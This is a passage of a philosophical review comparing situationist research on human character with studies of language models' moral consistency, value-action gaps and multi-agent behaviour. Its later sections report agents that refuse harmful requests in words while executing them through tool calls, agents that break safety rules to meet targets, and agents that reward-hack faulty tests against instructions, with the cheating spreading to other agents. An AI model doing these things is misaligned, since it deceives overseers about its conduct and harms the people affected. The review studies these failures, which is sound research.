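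The same problem affects newer work on other virtues. Miller (2026) lists a 2025 paper on patience with R. Michael Furr, and a forthcoming set of questionnaires that they and others developed to measure it. Researchers can use questionnaires to compare how patient people are, but they need a further argument to say who is patient enough to have the virtue. Miller's *How Much Trouble is Character In?* (2025) responds to Doris's book *Character Trouble*. His book *The Honesty Crisis* was forthcoming in mid-2026. If people have mixed traits, cheating could become more common because more situations make it easy, without anyone's character getting worse.

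### Whether people misjudge one another

If most people have mixed traits, it is usually false to call a friend generous or a colleague dishonest. Westra objects that if the theory were true, people would disagree about one another much more than they do. If doctors knew of only two viruses and a patient had a third that caused some symptoms of each, their diagnoses would depend on which symptoms they happened to see. Similarly, if Tom seems kind on one day and callous on another, people who see him on different days should disagree about him.

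People tend to agree about a person's character. In the studies Westra cites, people's ratings of their own Honesty-Humility correlated at about .43 to .54 with ratings by people who knew them. Agreement was higher when the two people knew each other better, and other people's ratings also predicted how fairly someone divided money in an economic game. Shared stereotypes are unlikely to explain all of this, so ordinary judgements of character probably reflect real differences between people.

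But these correlations mainly show that people agree about who is more honest than whom. They would be the same if everybody rated everyone else two points too high. Miller can accept that these comparisons are accurate, because he thinks some mixed traits are closer to virtue than others. Westra's evidence does not show that the people we call honest meet Miller's conditions for honesty.

A better objection, from Westra, is that the helping experiments almost always involve strangers. People spend about 60% of their social time with just 15 friends and relatives, and they judge one another's compassion largely by how they behave in such relationships. The review of Miller's 2013 book describes Maria, who is a loving mother to two adopted boys and runs a homeless shelter because she cares about the people in it. It would be odd to deny that she is compassionate just because she doesn't pick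 up papers that strangers drop.

Miller bases his conditions on common sense, so, as Westra points out, he cannot easily reject the ordinary standard as too low and insist that compassion include strangers. The reviewer suggests, as a compromise, that many people are compassionate parents or friends without being compassionate in general. These traits would be narrower than Miller's but much broader than compassion that depends on finding a dime. Researchers could test for them by studying whether guilt or embarrassment affects how people treat their own children and friends.

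### What holds a mixed trait together

Miller holds that a trait is identical to the set of dispositions that compose it. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* objects that he then needs to explain why a disposition belongs to one trait and not another. If he says that the disposition to tell the truth belongs to honesty because it is an honest disposition, his explanation is circular. If he lists the dispositions without mentioning the trait, he will face counterexamples. A list for temperance might include eating moderately, but the paper describes a hermit who normally fasted strictly and ate with six different visitors to be hospitable. The hermit still seems temperate because he controlled his appetite.

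The paper's solution is that a trait also has a goal, such as control over one's appetites, which determines which dispositions belong to it. It compares the dispositions to a statue's clay and the goal to the statue's shape. This solution fits mixed traits poorly because they seem to have no single goal. Tom ran after the stranger to relieve his guilt and cooked for his colleague to make her feel better. His guilt might also lead him to confess to his neighbour, which would not be helping a stranger. He may have a dislike of guilt, a fear of embarrassment and some concern for others rather than one trait for helping.

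Miller could reply that these are two descriptions of the same thing, since he thinks a trait is just its dispositions. His disagreement with Doris would then be mainly about how many settings each disposition covers. To find out how many, researchers would need to record people's aims as well as their behaviour, since people with different aims may behave alike in one setting and differently in the next.

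## Experiments that add irrelevant context or change the wording for language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same moral question hundreds of times and change a single detail, because they can start each conversation with no record of the last. They could not do this with the students who walked past a sick man in an alley or the callers who found a dime, because both groups would have remembered the first trial.

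A model's answer, like a person's, may change because a relevant detail justifies the change, because an irrelevant detail influenced it, or at random. Studies of models often don't distinguish between these causes.

### An unrelated story before the question

Shaw and colleagues used 60 "moral distractors", 30 short texts and 30 images, in place of the smells and noise that psychologists had used. A third were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. In one pleasant text, you wake up rested on a Saturday and read the newspaper over breakfast. In a neutral one, you brush hairspray out of your hair after a party. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a railway station. The team left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from ordinary duties.

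They added the texts to questions from three existing collections:

- MoralChoice has 1,367 short scenarios with two possible actions. In about half, one action is clearly right. The rest are dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide.
- Norm Bank contains everyday situations, and the models had to call each of 500 "good", "acceptable" or "wrong".
- The last collection was 250 longer posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault.

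Three of the models (Gemma, Llama and Qwen) were small, and the fourth was OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1.

In MoralChoice, the models had to answer with a single letter. The team read the probability a model gave each letter, averaged it over both orders of the options, and compared the results with and without the story. Suppose a story raises the probability of one action from 70% to 85% in one dilemma and lowers it from 70% to 55% in another. The average size of the shift is 15 points, but the net change is zero.

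In the dilemmas, the average size of the shift ranged from 10 to 21 points across models. GPT-4.1's answers shifted by an average of 10 or 11 points, but most of these shifts cancelled out, leaving a net change of no more than 2 points. The tone of the story made little difference. Qwen's answers moved by 20 or 21 points whether the story was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. Most of the effect seems to have come from adding any text at all.

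The table shows the average probability of the right action in the clear cases.

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (4 billion parameters) | 98% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Llama (3 billion) | 96% | 74% | 75% | 66% |
| Qwen (4 billion) | 98% | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Llama's fall of about 30 points is the paper's most striking result, but a story about hairspray accounts for 21 of those points, so only about 9 can be due to unpleasantness. The other models barely changed. Images had similar but weaker effects.

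GPT-4.1 looks much less steady on Norm Bank. Its average probability of calling a situation "wrong" was 55% with no story, 61% after a neutral one and 87% after an unpleasant one. All four models became harsher after unpleasant stories. Early experiments on disgust reported the same effect in people, but later ones mostly failed to find it. The team put these stories in the system prompt, where developers normally place standing instructions. A model may give text there more weight, so the larger effect could come from the story's position, the type of question or both.

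With the Reddit posts, the direction of the effect was unpredictable. Unpleasant stories made GPT-4.1 slightly less likely to clear the post's writer of blame but made Qwen much more likely to.

Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably reduce its effect. In the clear cases, the average shift after an unpleasant story went from 31 to 32 points for Llama and from 3 to 5 for Gemma, while GPT-4.1's stayed at about 1. Letting Qwen reason before answering made no real difference. This may be because Qwen treated the story as a clue in its written reasoning, which included the sentence "The user's previous experience with the roommate might influence their decision."

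That is a reasonable way to read the prompt, which is a story about "you" that continues with "Later" and ends with a question about what "you" would do. Someone predicting the behaviour of a character in a novel should take the character's bad morning into account. The experiment would test moral judgement more directly if the question were what the person *ought* to do.

Larger models may be more consistent, but not always. Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2025) put 25,200 queries to 24 models in *Can We Trust Them?* and found that larger ones were generally more consistent. Shaw's team found only a weak tendency in that direction. In the clear cases, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right action by 11 points in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, but by 2 points in the 4-billion-parameter one.

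### Labels, wording and the form of the question

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models dilemmas that a self-driving car might face, such as whether to hit pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill the passengers. The Royal Society's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* reports that labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change a model's choice, even though the labels are morally irrelevant.

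The phrasing of a question can also change a model's answer. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models tend to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation is logically the same. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague and when she asks whether she should keep quiet.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured random variation separately from the effects of wording. They collected 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum and had four models decide who was at fault. When they repeated a post unchanged, the models changed their verdicts 4% to 13% of the time. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, so most of those changes were probably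 random.

Changing the point of view had a larger effect. When the researchers retold the posts as neutral first-person or third-person accounts, 24.3% of verdicts changed. This change is harder to classify as irrelevant than a change of labels. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what makes them look bad, so a reader might reasonably trust a neutral narrator more. But the models were given the same facts in a different voice, with no independent account of the quarrel.

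Some of the other additions were weak evidence about who was likely to be at fault. A writer's admission that "this isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is more informative than her claim that all her friends support her, since she chose whom to ask. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that writers' self-justifications often backfired.

The form of the request mattered most. The researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions into the system prompt. Verdicts from these structured prompts agreed only 68% of the time. When the comparison also included a prompt with no instructions, the verdicts matched across all three versions in 36% of cases.

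That last figure probably exaggerates the inconsistency. Another model sorted the free-form replies into five categories, and two people who sorted a sample of them by hand agreed on only 66%. The researchers also chose equal numbers of posts for four types of verdict, so difficult cases made up a larger share of the sample than they do of the forum. Even so, a company that tests a model with one form of question can't assume that its customers will get the same answers when they use another form.

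### Contradictions within one ethical theory

A model might give different answers to versions of the same question because it applies a different moral theory each time. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to rule this out by keeping the theory fixed. They wrote scenarios about conflicts such as truth against consequences or fairness against efficiency. For each scenario, they wrote three versions of the question within deontology (which judges acts by moral rules), three within utilitarianism and three within virtue ethics.

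Software agents based on Google's Gemini then worked with human annotators to turn the answers into statements of modal logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. If one answer says that a doctor must tell a patient the truth and another says that she may lie to the same patient, the logical statements contradict each other. The three answers to each scenario form three pairs, and the researchers counted the pairs that contained a contradiction.

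The rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. There are several reasons not to read the highest figure as the chance that a model will contradict itself:

- The three versions introduced slightly different moral tensions as well as different wording, so some changed answers may have been justified.
- Each version produced one answer. The comparison can't separate the effect of rewording from the variation that would appear if the same question were repeated.
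- A rate of 78% is what seven contradictions in nine pairs would give, so it may rest on very few answers.
- The researchers counted opposite conditions that lead to the same result as an inconsistency. But "if he asks, tell him" and "if he doesn't ask, tell him" are compatible, and together they just mean "tell him".

The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, all small or medium-sized by current standards. The results are a good reason to distrust the moral reasoning of such models in long answers, but they are weak evidence about the strongest models.

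### Models released in 2026

The best evidence on more capable models comes from Google DeepMind. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas. In each conversation, a user asks for advice and mentions one consideration on each side.

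The models ignored irrelevant remarks, such as talk about the weather. They did clearly better than the small Llama model, though the tests were different. A remark about the weather in the middle of a conversation is obviously a change of subject, whereas Shaw's stories came just before the question and seemed to lead into it.

Other irrelevant features still had an effect. Reversing the order of the two considerations changed the verdict in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Spreading them over two messages instead of one changed the verdict in 10% to 24% of cases. When the user said which option they favoured, the models' judgements moved towards it by up to 6.5% on average, and the models also adjusted the reasons they gave.

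Reasonable people disagree about these dilemmas, so many of the verdicts may have been close. Tennant's team used the setting that makes answers least random, but models can still give different answers to the same prompt at that setting, and cost kept the team from repeating the experiment with other random seeds. Some of the verdicts would probably have changed even if the order had stayed the same. But order also affects the judgements of professional philosophers, so much of this effect could plausibly be real.

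### When a different answer may be better

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, deliberately changed features that many people consider morally relevant. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One variation adds that killing him could prevent further crimes. Another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your family.

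The researchers tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on up to 302 scenarios. They averaged the results over three forms of question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions, which removes much of the noise found in other studies. In most cases the variations made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the moral rule. Models that usually followed the rules shifted about as much as the others.

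These shifts shouldn't be counted as evidence of inconsistency, because the added details may be morally relevant. If killing the leader would also prevent other deaths, that is a further reason to do it, and a model would be wrong to ignore it. The screams are less clearly relevant, since anyone could already have guessed that the hostages were frightened. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it matters that the hostages are your family, because some moral theories require impartiality and others allow people to favour those close to them. Sauter and Schirmer accept that it is an open question how much of this sensitivity is desirable.

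An experiment needs both irrelevant and relevant changes to tell good judgement from giving the same answer regardless of the facts. A model that always answered "A" would pass every test that added only irrelevant stories, but would fail once researchers added a fact that made "B" the right answer.

### Why the human and model figures do not match up

Llama's fall of 30 points and the fall of 15 in the average bystander effect measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that the model is twice as easily swayed as people.

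The human figure is a difference between groups, and implies that the presence of others changed what at least 15% of people did. The model figure is a change in one model's probabilities, averaged over scenarios. Llama's probability of choosing the right action might have fallen from 96% to 66% in every scenario, which would still leave the right action as its most likely answer. Or Llama might have kept its answer in most scenarios and completely reversed it in nearly a third.

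Standardized effect sizes don't solve this, because they depend on which spread the researchers divide by. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed people, and reported that spelling out the benefits of breaking a rule shifted their choices by 8 percentage points, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.78. They divided by the spread of the shifts across 20 scenarios. Dividing by the spread of individual people's choices, as most experiments on people do, would give about 0.17, which is much closer to the 0.11 for disgust.

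The answer format also differs. Shaw's prompt for MoralChoice allowed only "A" or "B" and forbade replies beginning "I cannot". A seminary student in an alley could stop, call for help or tell someone at the next building, and a chatbot in ordinary use can ask a question or explain its doubts. Forcing a model to choose between two letters may make mild uncertainty look like a reversal.

The most important difference is that a model has only the prompt. A person who fills in a questionnaire near a smelly bin knows that the bin isn't part of the questionnaire, but a paragraph in front of a question in a prompt is usually there for a reason. Most tests also encourage models to treat every detail as significant. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* reviewed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence and found that almost all used scenarios that already highlighted the morally relevant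 features. Only one gave models a raw stream of information to pick those features out of.

A fair comparison would give people and models the same written stories, questions and possible answers. It would also include neutral stories of the same length to show how much any extra text matters. Each person would judge many different cases, some with a story and some without, so that researchers could estimate how easily that person is swayed. Researchers would also repeat some questions unchanged, after a long enough delay for people to forget their answers. The results would show where each model falls within the range of human susceptibility. Shaw's team tested no people, so their data can't show whether a person who had just read about the drunk man would do any better than the models.

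### People and models on the same questions

Sauter and Schirmer came closer to this. They gave 20 of their scenarios to 132 people, each of whom saw one version of each scenario. On average, people's answers shifted by 12 points when the person affected was someone close to them, about 10 when the suffering was vivid and 8 when the text spelled out the benefits. Spelling out the benefits, which had the smallest effect on people, had the largest effect on most models.

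The researchers also checked whether the scenarios that moved people most were the ones that moved each model most, and usually they were not. For GPT-5.1, the correlations were .06, .11 and .03 for the three types of variation. Across all 22 models, only six of the 66 correlations were high enough to be significant with 20 scenarios.

This does not prove that models and people respond to different things. Only about 33 people saw each version of a scenario, so the shift measured in a single scenario would typically be off by about 12 points, as much as the biggest average effect. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would have correlated poorly with these measurements. A survey with thousands of participants could settle the question.

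Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, argue that models have some human biases in a stronger form. According to Dolan, the models they studied consistently favoured inaction over action. People often favour inaction too, so this bias is at least recognisably human, unlike a preference for the word "no".

Personality questionnaires also allow a direct comparison between models and people. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models questionnaires and behavioural tasks that large samples of people had also completed. They concluded that the models' apparent traits mostly come from response bias, such as a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

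A model with a bias towards agreeing with everything will look like a very consistent extravert if all ten statements in a questionnaire are like "I enjoy parties". If five of them are like "I prefer to be alone", its answers will contradict one another and the trait will seem to vanish. Meyer's team found that a questionnaire's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on the share of statements for which the trait and the bias favoured opposite answers.

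Later papers give more support to the idea that models have profiles. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and relatively stable profiles. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) finds that the results of repeated tests contain stable information about which model is answering, though models are harder to recognise when the questions are in another language. It concludes that the profiles depend partly on the prompt but are not arbitrary products of it.

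These results are compatible with those of Meyer's team, because a bias can also be stable. A model that agrees with everything today will probably do so tomorrow, and researchers could tell it apart from one that prefers the middle of the scale. To show that a high honesty score reflects anything like honesty, researchers would have to check whether the model deceives people less when it has a task to complete.

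## Language models' stated values compared with their actions

Researchers measure a model's value-action gap by asking what it values, giving it a task where that value applies, and scoring how well its actions match its stated value. Studies differ most in what they count as an action, which ranges from choosing between two sentences to running commands on a computer.

### Choosing between written actions

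In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models on 56 values, such as equality, loyalty and social power, in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics. They asked each model whether it agreed with the value in each setting, and separately had it choose between two descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. GPT-4o-mini, for example, disagreed with social power in the setting of health in Nigeria, but chose the action that expressed it.

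Between 14% and 19% of each model's 7,392 pairs of answers conflicted. The paper's main measure, the F1 score, makes the gap look larger. It runs from 0 to 1, and ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The formula is

F1 = 2*B* / (2*B* + *M*),

where *B* is the number of times the model rejected a value in both tasks and *M* is the number of conflicts. It ignores all the cases in which the model accepted a value both times, which were the majority.

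These percentages overstate how consistent the models were, though. GPT-3.5's answers matched its actions 81% of the time, but the published figures imply that it chose the action expressing the value in about 97% of cases, including 1,385 in which it had rejected that value. With choices so lopsided, about 78% would match by chance. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched 85% of the time, against about 71% by chance. Its statements therefore helped somewhat to predict its choices, while GPT-3.5's were nearly useless for this.

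In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had 47 people and ten models fill in a standard questionnaire about ten values, then choose among four courses of action in dilemmas taken from Reddit. The questionnaire scores correlated with the choices at .41 for people and .32 for models. That difference is too small to mean much, because each correlation compares only ten values. The models also made almost identical choices to one another, so they are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

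The models' choices also correlated at .99 with the average person's, possibly because some options were better advice. In one dilemma, a parent is upset that an ex-partner plans to introduce their son to a new girlfriend without discussing it first. Proposing a meeting to clarify what the two had agreed is sensible whatever one's values, so choosing it reveals little about them.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had models write their own replies to people seeking advice, and another model judged which values each reply encouraged. On a scale where perfect agreement scores 1 and random answers score about 0.3, GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it replied immediately and 0.42 when it reasoned first. Reasoning also lowered agreement in two of the other three models and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash.

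This result is surprising if reasoning is supposed to help a model apply its values, but the scoring treats a model as neutral on any value its reply doesn't mention. A model that endorses kindness therefore loses marks for giving good pension advice without mentioning kindness, even though it has done nothing unkind.

### When the moral option costs something

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, put nine models in repeated games where acting morally reduced their payoff. In one game, a model plays the head of an AI company who can respect users' privacy or violate it to gain an advantage over a rival. If both companies respect privacy, they share the new users equally. If only one violates it, that company gets 75% of them. If both violate it, a scandal cuts the total to 60 users, which they split equally.

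Suppose two companies are competing for up to 100 new users. A company that violates users' privacy gains 75 users instead of 50 if its rival respects privacy, and 30 instead of 25 if its rival does not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company gains more users by violating privacy whatever its rival does, but if both do so, each gets 30 users instead of 50. The study also used a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, and other moral settings, such as a contract to report earnings truthfully.

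The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Every model cooperated more in the moral settings than in a neutral version of the games. GPT-4o's cooperation rose from 20% to 68%, so the moral description made a large difference, though it did not always outweigh the payoff. All the models behaved less morally when a low payoff could end the game early. In a test on two of the models, rewording the prompts changed scores by only about 2 points on average.

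Unlike the stories that Shaw and colleagues added to their prompts, a payoff gives an agent some reason to act. Refusing to cooperate with a partner who keeps breaking a contract may even be fair. Backmann's team also did not ask the models what they valued, so the experiment measures how far payoffs shift models away from the moral option, which they might not have endorsed anyway. A model told that it is a chief executive may be predicting what a chief executive would do.

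### Agents that use tools

In this research, an agent is a model that works through a task in steps and acts by writing tool calls. A tool call is a structured command that the surrounding program carries out, for example to send an email or open a file. Making a tool call is much closer to conduct than answering a multiple-choice question.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found that all of them sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through tool calls. For example, a model might write that it cannot share a patient's records but issue the command that retrieves them. There were still 219 such cases when the standing instructions stressed safety.

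*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models refused in conversation with what they did through tool calls. A model's refusal rate in conversation poorly predicted how safe its tool calls were. In the worst cases, models went ahead with 66% of the requests they had refused in conversation.

Pressure to meet a target can have a similar effect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) placed 12 models in 40 simulated workplaces where breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would help them hit a performance target. When later asked to evaluate their own actions, the models often judged them unethical.

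### Which human explanations carry over

People may fail to live up to their stated values because they were insincere, weak-willed or deceiving themselves, or because the question did not bring the real situation to mind. The last explanation applies most easily to language models. A questionnaire and a workplace task are very different prompts, and a model may connect the value with only one of them. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that web agents told to follow a user's values were still highly sensitive to whatever the page made prominent. But a difference between situations cannot fully explain why a model would refuse a request and carry it out in the same response.

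The agents that condemned their own rule-breaking may only appear weak-willed. A weak-willed person knows at the time that she is doing wrong, but these agents gave their verdicts only afterwards, when asked, and the question itself may have directed them to the ethics of the case. To test for weakness of will, researchers could ask some agents just before the decisive step whether it is wrong, and see whether those that say yes still take it. Asking might change what the agents do, so the test would also need a control group that is not asked.

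Insincerity and self-deception require more than a mismatch between stated values and actions. An insincere model would have to represent one view and report another, and a self-deceiving one would need something like a motive to think well of itself. None of these experiments tests for either. Rakshit's team often found that achievement and power appeared as values in a model's reasoning but not in its reply, but that is not enough to show that the model was hiding something.

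Training is a possible explanation with no exact human counterpart. If developers reward a model mostly for what it writes in conversation, it may learn to refuse a request in words but still issue the command that carries it out. Rakshit's team suggests that post-training may explain why some values appear in a model's reasoning but not in its replies. *Behavior Beyond Text* adds evidence from inside the models. The internal signal associated with refusing in conversation was weaker in four of five models when they selected an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so something else must also contribute.

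In the most direct test so far, a small one, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, then checked their tool calls. Three models became less willing to make harmful calls and still handled harmless requests normally. Two others stopped making calls even for harmless requests. Training on written refusals can therefore change what models do, but not reliably. A fuller test would train one copy of a model on written refusals and another on refusals during tasks, then compare both copies in both settings.

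### Real conversations

All these tests are artificial, and models may behave differently with real users. Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues (2025) avoided invented scenarios in *Values in the Wild* by mapping the values that appear in real interactions with language models. But to measure a gap between a model's stated values and its actions, researchers also need to know what the same model says it values. Users also bring different problems, so a model that stresses caution to one person and independence to another may be responding to a relevant difference. And most replies are advice, which is only one kind of conduct.

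### One agent or nine

Developers increasingly have agents work in teams, so their behaviour can be compared with the research on bystanders. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight coders, to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions said that a missed case would be fatal.

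The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brings the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

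With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two other Claude models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour in one kind of team therefore did not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

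Srinivasan's team attributes much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it if they did. The testing rate was low even though the researchers counted a team as having tested the software if any one of its nine agents did. Agents also tended to stay within their assigned parts of the job, which managers usually want.

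The table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases was caught than in an ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences in testing, discovering and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain (percentage points) | Gain left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
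| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work. The document, which set out the safety requirements before the work began, seems to have made agents more cautious without making them check more. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and the gain from the group chat was small enough to be due to chance.

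The three behaviours statistically explain 84% of the gap between single agents and teams, but the evidence for that figure has weaknesses. The researchers did not randomly assign which agents would test. The model that classified the behaviours had to support each classification with a quotation, but it also had information about how well each team's software had performed, which could have influenced it. On the news job, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The experiments with a safety lead are better evidence that responsibility matters, because the researchers varied responsibility directly.

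### Agents serving different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each working for a different user, with a single agent that served all the users. The agents in a team had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, and the single agent achieved 64%.

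A smaller share of agents acted in larger teams. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted in teams of four and 10% in teams of 16, so the average number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, but the average number of active agents rose from about 3.3 to 4. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause.

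Some of the failures had mechanical causes. In tasks where agents placed a group food order or booked a trip, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not yet reached the text it was working from. The researchers reran failed attempts and blocked the agent from completing the order until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. The agents had no sign that a message was waiting until the software delivered it, so their failure is harder to call careless than that of a person who orders before opening her messages.

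In the clinic, the team of Opus 5 agents missed some urgent patients whose details arrived over several calls. In 80% of those cases, at least one agent eventually had all the facts, so unread messages do not fully explain the misses. Telling the agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what they heard raised the team's overall success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

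### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents copy one another's cheating. Agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, including a faulty one that no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to the tests anyway, for example by making the program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

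When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat was not enough to stop it spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Without warnings from honest agents, the overall rate after three rounds would have been 30% instead of 12%. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second of the two problems Vaid gave the networks, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

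The agents' behaviour also depends on the model. About 80% of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid considers whether the record acts as permission or supplies a method that works, and there is evidence for both. Telling agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, even though they were given no method. Many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, which showed them a method without giving permission.

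Models closely resemble human bystanders in one respect. The same model, with the same rule in its instructions, behaves differently depending on what others have done, just as people who heard a woman scream were less likely to help when a stranger beside them ignored her. Others' behaviour can be evidence of whether there is an emergency or, for a model, of what the rules really allow.

In other respects, the human and agent results are alike only in how they are described. Fear of embarrassment may keep a person in her chair, but none of these experiments found evidence of embarrassment or fear in an agent, and neither is needed to explain the results. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's, so most of the effect did not depend on having a teammate.

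## Social support and expectations as sources of consistency

Other people can make someone's conduct more reliable as well as less reliable. Milgram's volunteers, for example, were much more likely to defy the experimenter after seeing others refuse. Some philosophers conclude that people who want to behave well should rely less on inner strength and more on *social scaffolding*, meaning the relationships, roles, expectations and institutions that help a person act consistently.

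### Virtue that depends on other people

In an influential proposal in 2000, the philosopher Maria Merritt accepted that much apparently virtuous conduct depends on particular social settings, but denied that virtue has to be self-sufficient.

Imagine a nurse, Ruth, who always reports her own mistakes. Her colleagues report theirs too, and the manager thanks them for it. On a ward where everybody hid their mistakes, Ruth might gradually start hiding hers. She can still count as honest on Merritt's view, as long as her honesty is steady and the relationships that sustain it are likely to last.

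An Aristotelian will object that this is not yet virtue, because Ruth's honesty seems to depend partly on her ward and not on a firm character of her own. The objection has force because institutions can change for the worse, and people like the Auschwitz doctor Wirths can change with them.

Merritt replies by turning from Aristotle to David Hume, who valued character traits because they are useful or agreeable to the people who have them or to others. Ruth's patients are safer because she reports her mistakes, whether or not her colleagues help to keep her honest. Aristotle also thought that adults need good laws as well as a good upbringing, so the two views differ less in practice than in theory.

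The Humean reply is convincing as long as the support lasts. But Ruth's honesty would fail where people hide their mistakes, which is where honesty matters most. *Virtue ethics and situationism* similarly objects that empirically plausible accounts of character tend to weaken virtue until it loses its usual scope and exemplary status. It proposes instead that virtue is proper deliberation that a person sustains for herself.

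However, people depend on social support to different degrees. Someone who stays honest in any workplace with at least one honest colleague is much less fragile than someone who needs a whole ward of honest colleagues. Researchers could measure this by following nurses as they rotate between wards and recording how quickly their reporting changes.

### Choosing and changing situations

Merritt recommends choosing social situations carefully, as in Doris's advice to decline dinner with a flirtatious colleague. Alfano points out that this temptation is easy to recognise and avoid. Loud noises and bad moods are much harder to avoid, and a mood can affect conduct even when a person's relationships stay the same. People also cannot plan when they will come across a sick man in a doorway.

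People also have to know their own weaknesses. A man who would jump in front of a train to save a stranger might be too embarrassed to contradict his boss, so he needs support in meetings. Alfano imagines a test that would tell people which local traits they have, so that they could plan their lives around them, but admits that psychology is far from providing one.

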